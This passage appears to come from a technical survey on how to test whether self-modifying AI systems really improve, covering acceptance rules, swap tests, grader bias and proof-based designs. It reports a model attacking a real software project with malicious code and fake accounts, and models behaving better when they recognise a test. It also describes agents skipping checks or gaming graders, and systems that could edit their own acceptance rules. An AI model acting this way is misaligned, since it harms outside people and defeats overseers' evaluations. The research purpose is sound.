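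| REUSE | The candidate is no better than the baseline | A 5% chance of any in the run | Randomly sampled tasks, and an improver that sees only decisions |
| TRUST | The candidate is at least 10 points worse | An expected share of 30% of accepted updates | Reuse inflates scores by no more than β allows |

TRUST compares each candidate with the latest baseline, so the losses it tolerates can add up even with no false acceptances. This did not happen in the experiments, where the largest average fall from an earlier peak in any setting was 0.27 points. REUSE can check for such a decline by comparing the current system directly with the starting one. With 2,000 examples, this comparison certified an average gain of at least 3.1 points, when the true gain was about 7.0.

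### The cost in missed improvements

A rule that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so a fair comparison also has to count the good candidates that it turns away. Gao and colleagues report these figures for each combination of benchmark and model. Averaged over all six, they are:

| Rule | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain (points) |
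|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |

TRUST missed about six in seven improvements and PACE missed eleven in twelve, yet both ended with scores close to the greedy rule's. A few large gains probably accounted for most of the progress. These fractions are rough, since each rule led its improver to different candidates and some apparent improvements were noise. TRUST had the highest final score in four of the six settings, and the greedy rule did in the other two.

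SGM's poor result comes largely from its choice of test. The Hoeffding test subtracts a margin from the measured gain, and that margin depends only on the number of tasks and the range of possible differences, not on how often the two versions tie. With 200 tasks, a candidate must lead by about 17 points to pass at the 5% level, even before SGM divides its error budget. If the two versions disagree on 9% of tasks, an ordinary paired test requires a lead of 3.5 points. A sign test with the same divided budget would have missed fewer improvements.

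Sun and colleagues do not report what share of improving candidates REUSE accepted, and nobody has compared it with TRUST on the same tasks. The available figures suggest that REUSE needs a large development set for screening to be practical. A developer who can easily undo an edit may prefer the looser guarantee of TRUST or PACE. If an edit could do lasting damage, limiting the chance of any false acceptance justifies missing more improvements, because the improver can propose a rejected idea again.

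## Better systems and better improvement processes

An acceptance rule such as REUSE can show that every edit a self-modifying system kept was a real improvement, but not that the system became better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a fixed way of updating agents can still produce a series of better agents.

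### Five claims about a self-improving system

The *loop* of a self-modifying system is the whole cycle of proposing, testing and keeping changes. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues separate five claims that researchers make about such systems, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence often offered instead |
|---|---|---|
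| The final system is better | A comparison with the original on tasks unused for selection, with equal budgets and an independent grader | A higher score on the tasks that guided the run, or a count of accepted changes |
| Gains accumulate | Scores for successive versions on one fixed set of unused tasks | Rising scores on the tasks that guided the run, or one test at the end |
| The loop works again from a fresh start | Two or more complete runs, each tested on unused tasks | Repeated scoring of the system that one run produced |
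| The improver got better | The earlier and later improvers compared on the same starting system with the same budget | A better final system, or the fact that the system can edit its improver |
| The improver's gains grow | That comparison repeated over a stated period, with the total cost | Scores that rise faster and faster, or a few good rounds |

The claims don't follow from one another. A loop can produce a better system every time it is run without improving the system in every round, and an improver can get better during a run that has stopped producing better systems. A developer who claims only that its product is better needs only the evidence in the first row.

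Rising scores and accepted changes are weak evidence of improvement because a loop that achieves nothing produces them too. Suppose a loop tests 99 useless proposals and keeps each one that beats the highest score so far. If the errors in the scores are unrelated, the nth score, counting the baseline as the first, has a 1/n chance of being the highest yet. The loop will therefore keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 proposals on average. The recorded score will also rise because of the winner's curse, though true performance never changes.

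New tasks don't solve the problem if the grader is wrong. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model trained on its own judgements of its answers. Its judge passed 72% of the answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so switching to another company's model may not make a grader independent.

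A system can also improve at first and then almost stop. ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, cut the error rate on its feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, so about four fifths of the total gain came from the first round.

People may also be doing some of the improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules. A robotics loop from 2026 needed about two human repairs for every skill change it accepted, and its robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. Anyone who claims that a loop improves itself should report how often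 people intervened.

### A rising score with an unchanged improver

Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. It can't open large files, it misreads error messages, and it doesn't run the tests. The improver repairs one fault per round, in that order. Of the 60 tasks the agent fails, it fails 4 because of the first fault alone, 8 because of the first two, and 16 because of all three. The other 32 would be too hard for it even without these faults.

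The score rises from 40 to 44, then to 52 and 68. The gains double each round, although the improver does the same amount of work every time. The last repair gained the most because it removed the only remaining obstacle on 16 tasks. An observer might mistakenly conclude that the improver is getting better, especially if it rewrote its own instructions before round three.

Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. If s₁ and I₁ are the system and improver in round one, and s₃ and I₃ those in round three, the difference between the two rounds' gains is

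g(s₃, I₃) − g(s₁, I₁) = [g(s₃, I₃) − g(s₃, I₁)] + [g(s₃, I₁) − g(s₁, I₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the improver, and the second is the effect of giving it a different system to work on. In the example, the gain grew from 4 points to 16, and all 12 extra points come from the second bracket. Gains can also shrink as a system nears its best possible score, even if the improver is getting better.

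### The swap test

A *swap test* measures the effect of changing the improver directly. The developer gives identical copies of one system to the earlier and later improvers, allows both the same budget, and compares the resulting systems on unused tasks. In the invented example, the scores would be:

| Improver | Working on the original agent (40) | Working on the agent after two rounds (52) |
|---|---|---|
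| From round one | 44 | 68 |
| From round three | 44 | 68 |

The two rows are identical, so the improver has not changed in any way that matters. The original run provided only two of the four results, the 44 in the top row and the 68 in the bottom row. Chen and colleagues prove that if each version of the system always comes with the same improver, rerunning the process can't separate the improver's effect from the system's, however many times it is done. To separate them, the developer has to pair an improver with a system it wasn't paired with during the run.

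Some agents edit their own code, so the agent and the improver are one program. To compare versions as improvers, a developer can give the earlier and later ones another program to improve. The STOP paper applied successive versions of a code-writing program that rewrites itself to the same tasks and initial solutions. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

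In a test of another system, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system and the original improver added 4.9. Each run of an improver is one observation, so the strength of the evidence from this 2.3-point difference depends on how much results vary between runs. If their standard deviation were 2 points, a test would need about 12 runs with each improver to have 80% power. A test of AIDE², a system that redesigns AI research agents, compared an agent the system had discovered with one built by people, using three runs of each as the improver. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

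Everything except the improver must be identical, and equal starting scores don't guarantee this. Two agents that both solve 40 tasks may have different faults, and one agent's faults may be much easier to fix. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison involving SwarmRSI because the research notes it inherited contained parts of solutions. They also rejected one involving the Hyperagents system because its developers had moved the agent that does the tasks along with its improver.

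A more common experiment runs the loop once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. Comparing the two runs shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run, which may be all a developer needs to know. Because the runs soon produce different systems, the comparison doesn't show whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same starting system.

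### How often researchers make these tests

Chen and colleagues searched a preprint archive for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 tested a working loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursively self-improving. Those 90 reported the following evidence:

| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
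|---|---|
| Any test beyond the tasks that guided the run | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more complete runs, each tested beyond the guiding tasks | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Tests of successive versions, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test with equal budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

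Cost probably explains some of the gaps. A complete run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts, and 66 of the studies reported only one run or didn't say how many they did. But 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver made some comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new method. Seven of them compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Three started both improvers from the same system but didn't state that the budgets were equal, and nine tested something else, such as a frozen evaluator or a different method. Many of these researchers had therefore paid for an experiment that could not show whether their improver was better.

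The figure of 60% is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding, which meant reading each paper and recording what it reported. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, and another reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Of the 22 studies in the sample that call their systems self-improving, ten (45%) tested on unused tasks and three (14%) tested two or more complete runs. With so few papers, the 95% interval for the 45% figure is 27% to 65%. The count of 4 out of 26 is more reliable, because a coder who had not seen the earlier results checked all 26 comparisons.

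The search also missed research that doesn't use the phrase, so Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works from another survey and found a similar pattern. Five tested two or more complete runs. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP put its earlier and later improvers through a matched swap test. All these figures count reported tests, so they don't show how many of the systems work.

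### Repeated runs of agents that learn

Rerunning a loop matters because a chance event early in a run can affect everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues retested two methods that let web-browsing agents keep notes from one task to the next (*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, August 2026). Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures. The researchers ran each method three times on three benchmarks, mainly with the model GPT-5-mini.

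Keeping notes increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, though a standard deviation from three runs is only a rough estimate. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for sharing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs with those models still differed by as much as 13.2 and 9.4 points, respectively, so a single run is poor evidence with any of the three models.

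In the map tasks, the agent sometimes estimated a driving route from the straight-line distance when the map website failed to load. The estimate was occasionally good enough to earn a reward, so the agent saved the trick in its notes. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the trick in later tasks.

The benefit also depended on the order of the tasks. The default order tends to put easy ones first, which gives the agent successes to learn from. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the score on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, from 54.8% without notes to 56.3%. In two random orders it scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points worse than the agent without notes. The random orders matter more to a company, because customers won't send their easy requests first. But on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without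 notes in every order.

Ye and colleagues traced part of the problem to missing information. The model that wrote the notes was not told, for example, that the agent could use only a browser, so it recommended methods the agent could not carry out. Giving it the grading criteria, the error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss in the random orders.

A learning method has less to add when the starting agent is already strong. ReasoningBank reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model and a better harness, scored 55.3% on the same number of tasks without any notes. Over all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank's gain was 1.5 points with three runs (p = 0.23) and 1.4 points with six (p = 0.07), so there may be a small benefit, but the evidence is inconclusive.

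### Relevant, irrelevant and shuffled experience

An agent that does better after practice hasn't necessarily learned anything. In Minecraft, for example, it might still be carrying a tool it made earlier. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a Minecraft benchmark designed to rule this out. The agent first practises on one set of tasks. Before the target task, the researchers reset the world, empty the agent's inventory and let it keep only a declared record, such as its written memory.

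They also vary what the agent practised. One group has no earlier experience, one has practised related tasks, one has practised unrelated tasks, and one has practised the related tasks in a shuffled order. The last two groups work like the sham controls in reinforcement learning. If unrelated practice helps as much as related practice, the gain doesn't come from anything specific to the related tasks. The average share of stages that the agents completed, over five seeds, was:

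| Target task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Related but shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft with another kind of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Make a wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Make a stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience never beat having no experience on this measure. Compared with the average of the unrelated and shuffled groups, it was 5 points better on the wood task and no better on either tool task. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −72 to +82, and without one lucky seed the difference would be −19 points. On the two tool tasks, the agents with related experience made more progress during practice and used more calls to the planning model, so they did not lack opportunities to learn.

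These results provide no evidence of learning, but they don't rule it out. The intervals for the tool tasks are wide enough to include a benefit or loss of 10 to 15 points. The agents were also weak players, and most runs ended before the agent had made a stick. If an agent can't collect wood, remembering how to make a stone tool won't affect its score. Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to the agents, tasks and practice budgets they tested.

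### Judging an agent by its descendants

Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to which version of a system to develop further. Some coding agents build a family tree, in which each new agent is an edited copy of an earlier one. Two such systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), favour agents with high benchmark scores as parents. This assumes that agents with high scores will also have good descendants.

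Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and proposed an alternative (HGM) that judges an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. HGM adds up every task attempt in the clade and calculates

successes / (successes + failures).

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants passed 20 of 60, while agent B passed 10 of 20 and its descendants passed 40 of 60. A's own score is higher, 60% against 50%, but its clade passed only 40% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for B's. HGM would usually choose B as the next parent, but it chooses partly at random so that agents with short records still get a chance.

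After each search had finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's measure predicted the best average score among an agent's descendants. To avoid circularity in HGM's case, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. They weighted the correlations by the number of task attempts behind each prediction:

| System | Basis for prediction | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot, a multi-language coding test |
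|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Benchmark score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | Benchmark score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | Results of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Benchmark scores accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation (the squared correlation) in the two systems that used them. Noise must explain some of this weakness, because a score from a few tasks is a poor guide even to the agent's own ability. The advantage of using clades is also less certain than it looks in the table. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Each system's correlation appears to come from its own family tree, so the three systems weren't predicting the same outcomes. A large clade also has more chances than a small one to contain a high score by luck.

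HGM's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for DGM's and 30 for SICA's. All three started from an agent that solved 24. A lead of two tasks, on tasks that had guided the search, is weak evidence that HGM searches better than DGM, though HGM used less than half the processor time. The evidence that HGM can improve an agent is stronger. In a longer search using all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it produced an agent that solved 40.1% of 207 tasks outside that set, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. The gain may not carry over to every benchmark, because in a later experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, an agent produced by HGM did 3.4 points worse on SWE-bench Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a newer system that solved 78.3% of the same 60 tasks, but that system used a different model, so the scores can't show which search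 method is better.

Because the correlations are weak, an acceptance rule can judge a candidate's score correctly and still make the wrong choice for later improvement. Suppose an edit makes an agent much better at rewriting code but lowers its benchmark score by 1 point. A rule that accepts only higher scores will reject the edit, and adding test tasks will only make the rejection more certain. REUSE would also reject it. TRUST might accept it, but only because its rule tolerates small losses. The rule doesn't measure the agent's ability to produce better successors.

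A new candidate has no descendants yet, so a system can't immediately judge it by them. HGM therefore keeps the whole family tree and can return to a lower-scoring agent later. Wang and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which instead accepts changes provisionally. At each checkpoint, it undoes the changes that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward.

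Developers can avoid part of this conflict by deciding separately which version to release and which to build on. A released version needs a good score on unused tasks and has to pass tests for harm. A version kept only as a parent can score a little lower if its descendants do well. But keeping many branches takes more compute and gives the system more candidates to choose from, which makes the winner's curse worse.

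## Assumptions that self-modification can break

When a candidate passes a test, the developer has learned how it scored on certain tasks, according to a certain grader, while under test. To conclude that the modification is safe to keep, the developer needs four more premises:

- The tasks represent future use.
- The grader is independent of the system.
- The system behaves under test as it does elsewhere.
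- The edit does not change the tasks the system will face.

Someone who changes one line of a prompt can often take these assumptions for granted. The assumptions are less likely to hold for a self-modifying system, which may make hundreds of edits that nobody reads and keep the ones that score well, regardless of why they do.

### An edit outside the evaluation set

Suppose a coding agent edits its own code to skip the final checks in any project with more than 10,000 files, and no project in the evaluation set is that large. The modified agent behaves exactly like the original on every task in the set. Its scores have the same distribution as they would after an edit that changed nothing, so no procedure that uses only those scores can tell the two edits apart.

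If a harmful edit doesn't change scores on the test tasks, a test for harm at the 5% level will flag it about 5% of the time, the same rate as for a harmless edit. A stricter level lowers both rates. With enough runs, the harmful edit will pass a non-inferiority test at any margin, because the difference on these tasks is zero. Ablation also misses the harm. When the developer removes the edit, the score stays the same, so the edit appears to do nothing.

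Fresh tasks can expose the edit only if some of them involve large projects. If one real task in a thousand does, a sample of 1,000 will contain none 37% of the time, and a single extra failure would hardly change the average. If the edit's effect depends on a condition that hasn't occurred yet, such as a date next year, no sample of today's tasks will expose it.

Other evidence can reveal a change that takes effect only in projects larger than those tested. A reviewer would easily spot code that checks the number of files, but not a comparable change in a model's weights. A coverage tool, which records which lines of code run during a test, would show that the new lines never ran. Testers can build unusually large projects, and the developer can watch for failures after release and keep the old version ready. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that satisfied a check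 without doing the task the check was meant to verify. Its developers discovered this from the record of its code changes.

The best defence of the premise about future use is that real improvements often carry over to new tasks. Sakana AI found that a version of its agent improved using only Python tasks also did better in Rust, C++ and Go. A developer can also work out how much unfamiliar work a gain could withstand. Suppose a candidate gains 3 points on familiar tasks, and a share q of future tasks are of kinds that the evaluation set lacks. If the candidate loses L points on those, its overall gain is

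3(1 − q) − Lq.

If the candidate scores 10 points lower than the baseline on the unfamiliar tasks, the gain disappears when q reaches 23%. In the worst case, where the baseline always succeeds on those tasks and the candidate always fails, it disappears at 3%. A developer who knows that nearly all future work will resemble the test can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the rest. Chen and colleagues call the opposite situation a "scope gap", such as when a claim about open-ended work rests on tests of code.

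### Errors that two graders share

A self-modifying system often uses one judge to choose its edits and another to check the final result. The second judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues express this by writing the second judge's score for a system c as

true performance + λ b(c) + noise,

where b(c) is the first judge's bias in favour of c, and λ is the extent to which the second judge shares that bias. With λ = 0 it shares none of it, and with λ = 1 it shares all of it. If the noise averages zero, the measured gain exceeds the true gain, on average, by

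λ × [b(final system) − b(original system)].

For the model that trained on its own judgements, the judge's bias rose by 22 points while true performance stayed the same. A second judge with λ = 1 would measure a 22-point gain, and one with λ = 0.5 an 11-point gain. Adding tasks would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the error.

The error can also build up. The loop keeps edits that raise the first judge's score, which an edit can do by improving the work or by exploiting the judge's bias, for instance towards long answers. If each accepted edit raises the bias by at least half a point and λ is 0.6, 40 accepted edits will inflate the measured gain by at least 12 points. The acceptance rules with formal guarantees don't prevent this, since they limit mistakes caused by chance and treat the grader's verdicts as correct.

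Many tasks have an objective check, such as running the code, which can also be used to measure λ. Suppose the gain is 5 points by the objective check, 25 by the first judge and 13 by the second. The first judge overstates the gain by 20 points and the second by 8, so λ is about 0.4. For tasks without such a check, Chen and colleagues suggest a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled answers. An objective check covers only the property it tests, so code that passes every unit test may still be insecure or impossible to maintain.

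If the system edits its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. A judge that becomes 2 points more lenient each round will make the scores rise steadily even if the system's performance never changes. Rescoring every version with one fixed judge removes this drift, but not any bias the fixed judge had from the start.

### Systems that recognise a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. To find out whether this was an isolated case, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and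 colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, two newer Claude models.

The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Anthropic has suggested that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

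Test recognition alone can explain the whole improvement only if it is almost universal. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs, the same rate as Mythos 5, when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. Its overall rate would be 0.3% only if it suspected a test in 99.5% of runs. A mixture of the two causes therefore seems more likely. But we can't tell how common recognition is from the models' written reasoning, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity found such unwritten suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts of an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

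A self-modifying system could come to behave better during evaluation than elsewhere without anyone intending it. An acceptance rule rewards good behaviour only on the evaluation set, so an edit that makes the agent more careful just when a task looks artificial will score as well as one that makes it more careful everywhere.

Asking a system what it would do is an even weaker test. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the July attack, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four statements had been added. But even with 16, it attacked in every run in which it resumed the task. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3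 of 25 runs.

Comparing two versions requires weaker assumptions than measuring one in absolute terms. If the baseline and the candidate recognise the test equally often and react to it in the same way, the effect of recognition largely cancels. That is plausible for an edit to a search tool, but less plausible for one that makes the agent more capable or changes its safety instructions. The developer can check by comparing how often each version mentions being tested, and can make recognition harder by building the tasks from records of real use.

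If a system recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. During the July attack, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

### Edits that change later tasks

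An evaluation set contains tasks from before the edit, but the edit may affect what comes next. Suppose 80% of a shop's emails are simple and 20% are complicated, and the shop's agent gets these shares of them right:

| Version | Simple emails | Complicated emails | Old mix (20% complicated) | New mix (60% complicated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 28% | 60% | 44% |
| Candidate | 73% | 23% | 63% | 43% |

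The candidate scores 3 points higher than the old version on the old mix of emails, and a large paired test would correctly detect this. Its clearer answers then spare many customers a second simple question, so most of the remaining emails are complicated. On this new mix, the old version would have scored 1 point higher than the candidate.

The baseline would also have done much worse on the new emails, so the fall from 63% to 43% doesn't by itself show that the edit was a mistake. An edit that helps with every kind of task will help with any mix of them. The developer should therefore report the results for each kind separately and recalculate the average when the mix changes. An A/B test can measure part of the effect directly if each customer always deals with the same version and customers don't influence one another.

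A self-modifying system is more exposed to this problem because it creates much of its own future work. Later versions have to read the code earlier ones wrote, and may learn from their notes. Sengupta observes that such a system produces its own data, its own evaluator and the set of changes it searches, whereas most theorems about learning assume these are fixed independently. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

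Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues as an example of a loop that can still settle down. In this loop, a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version helped to produce. Let ε be how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, and let γ and β be the least and greatest curvature of the loss. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, a distance of 8 units falls to at most 1 in three rounds. This is some reassurance about small edits with small effects, but the theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. A stable model is also only the best response to the data that its own use creates, so it isn't necessarily a good one.

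### Proof in place of testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, with its demand for proof, avoids sampling tasks altogether. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed a similar design in 2014. One component, the suggester, proposes an action a, which may be a rewrite of the whole system, together with a formal proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f).

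Here, o is what the system has observed, f is a safe default action, and EU is expected utility, or how well the system expects its goals to turn out. Another component, the verifier, checks the proof. The system takes action a if the proof is valid and f otherwise. The suggester can be clever and unreliable because the verifier rejects faulty proofs.

A proof can cover inputs that no evaluation set contains. In the example of the coding agent that skips its checks, the system would have to account for large projects before it could prove that the edit helped. But the proof is about a formal description of the world and the goal, so if that description omits large projects, the proof will too.

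Such proofs are rarely obtainable, mainly because that description is hard to write. For the shop's email agent, it would have to include how customers write, what they want and how they react to a reply. The agent's behaviour also depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them that adding a sentence to a prompt will help. The claim may not be true in every case, since most useful edits help with some tasks and harm others. Narrower properties are much easier to prove, for instance that a program never writes outside its own folder. A developer can therefore use proofs to enforce limits and tests to measure performance. Fallenstein and Soares similarly consider formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code.

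The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests in place of proof, which its developers judged impractical. According to Sakana AI, the agent raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, the same benchmarks that guided the search. No proof-based system has a comparable record on such tasks, but using tests instead of proof meant relying on all four premises.

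### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with a perfect description of the world, a system that demands proofs may be unable to approve a copy of itself. Suppose it accepts proofs in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and is considering a successor that will also accept proofs in T. It would like to reason that the successor will depart from the safe default only with a proof that this does no harm, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor will therefore do at least as well as the default. To use the middle step, it needs this principle for every statement φ:

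if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the principle implies that T never proves a contradiction, so T would be proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe. Without the principle, the argument fails and the system can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, who proved a stronger version of Gödel's theorem.

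Too much trust in successors causes a different failure. Suppose a system's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that if it waits, its identical successor will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This *procrastination paradox* doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system that used probabilities instead of proofs and ran into almost the same problem.

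They also describe two partial solutions. In the first, each version trusts only a slightly weaker theory than its own. A system that starts with theory T₇ can hand over to a successor with T₆, and so on down to T₀, so it can rewrite itself only seven times. The second allows unlimited rewrites, but each version trusts its successor only about statements of a restricted form, such as "for every time t, the system has not destroyed the world by time t", if a computer could check this for each t. They leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

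Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, because a developer can measure what a successor does without first establishing that its reasoning is sound. The measurement still needs an independent grader, because a system that judges its own successor may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

### Edits that expand what a system can represent

Some edits improve a system within a fixed range of possible answers, and others enlarge the range. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A better training method leaves the program's range of possible answers unchanged, while raising the polynomial's degree expands it. A polynomial of degree d can produce any pattern of labels on d + 1 points, so one of degree 499 can fit 500 training examples perfectly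 even if the labels are random. Each higher degree fits the examples at least as well, so a system that rewards itself for fit and flexibility may keep raising the degree.

The *VC dimension* of a family of predictors is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that a system could reach by editing itself. They prove that the system can learn reliably from a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution of the data if and only if the VC dimension of this family is finite.

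The reason is easiest to see when the dimension is infinite. For any number of examples m, there are then 2m points that the family can label in every possible way. If the labels are random, seeing m of them gives a system no information about the rest. It will get about half of the unseen points wrong, or a quarter of the total, even though the family contains a perfect predictor.

Their remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions. The new predictors must belong to a reference family whose VC dimension is at most K, and the error on a separate validation set must fall by at least

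2ε + τ,

where τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that is likely for any predictor in the reference family. Up to a constant, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

The developer has to fix the reference family and the cap before seeing any validation results. The bound then covers every predictor the system could propose, so the system can reuse the same validation set for any number of edits. If the system could choose the family afterwards, it could pick one containing a predictor that fits the validation set by chance. As long as the cap is in place and the bound holds, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. If a system starts with an error of 40% and the best predictor in its family has an error of 10%, it can therefore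 accept at most 30 edits when τ is 1 percentage point.

Capping the VC dimension of each edit's family of predictors does not cap the VC dimension of all the families combined. If every edit replaces one fixed predictor with another, each family has only one member and a VC dimension of zero, but together the predictors might still produce every possible pattern of labels.

The rule is hard to satisfy in practice. If the constant is 1, K is 50 and δ is 5%, then with 10,000 validation examples ε is about 7.3 points, and a candidate must lead by 14.6 points plus τ. For agents, even finding a useful cap is difficult. At most 2ᵇ prompts fit into b bits, so the VC dimension of a model that can change only its prompt is at most b. A prompt of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, which makes ε about 89 points, too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues consider it a key open problem to find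 caps that remain valid when several kinds of edit are combined.

A system that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of tasks, but it won't necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do far better on new data than these worst-case bounds suggest, and a developer can always test a particular candidate on fresh tasks, however large the family it came from. The theorem also assumes that the task distribution stays fixed, so it doesn't cover edits that change later tasks.

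The guarantee also fails if the system can edit the rule itself. A system that gains from larger families has a reason to raise the cap, so Wang and colleagues propose making the rule unchangeable, having something outside the system enforce it, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the cap. The last option needs its own enforcement, which the system might also be able to edit. For most developers, the practical solution is to deny the improver permission to change the acceptance rule, the grader and the evaluation tasks.
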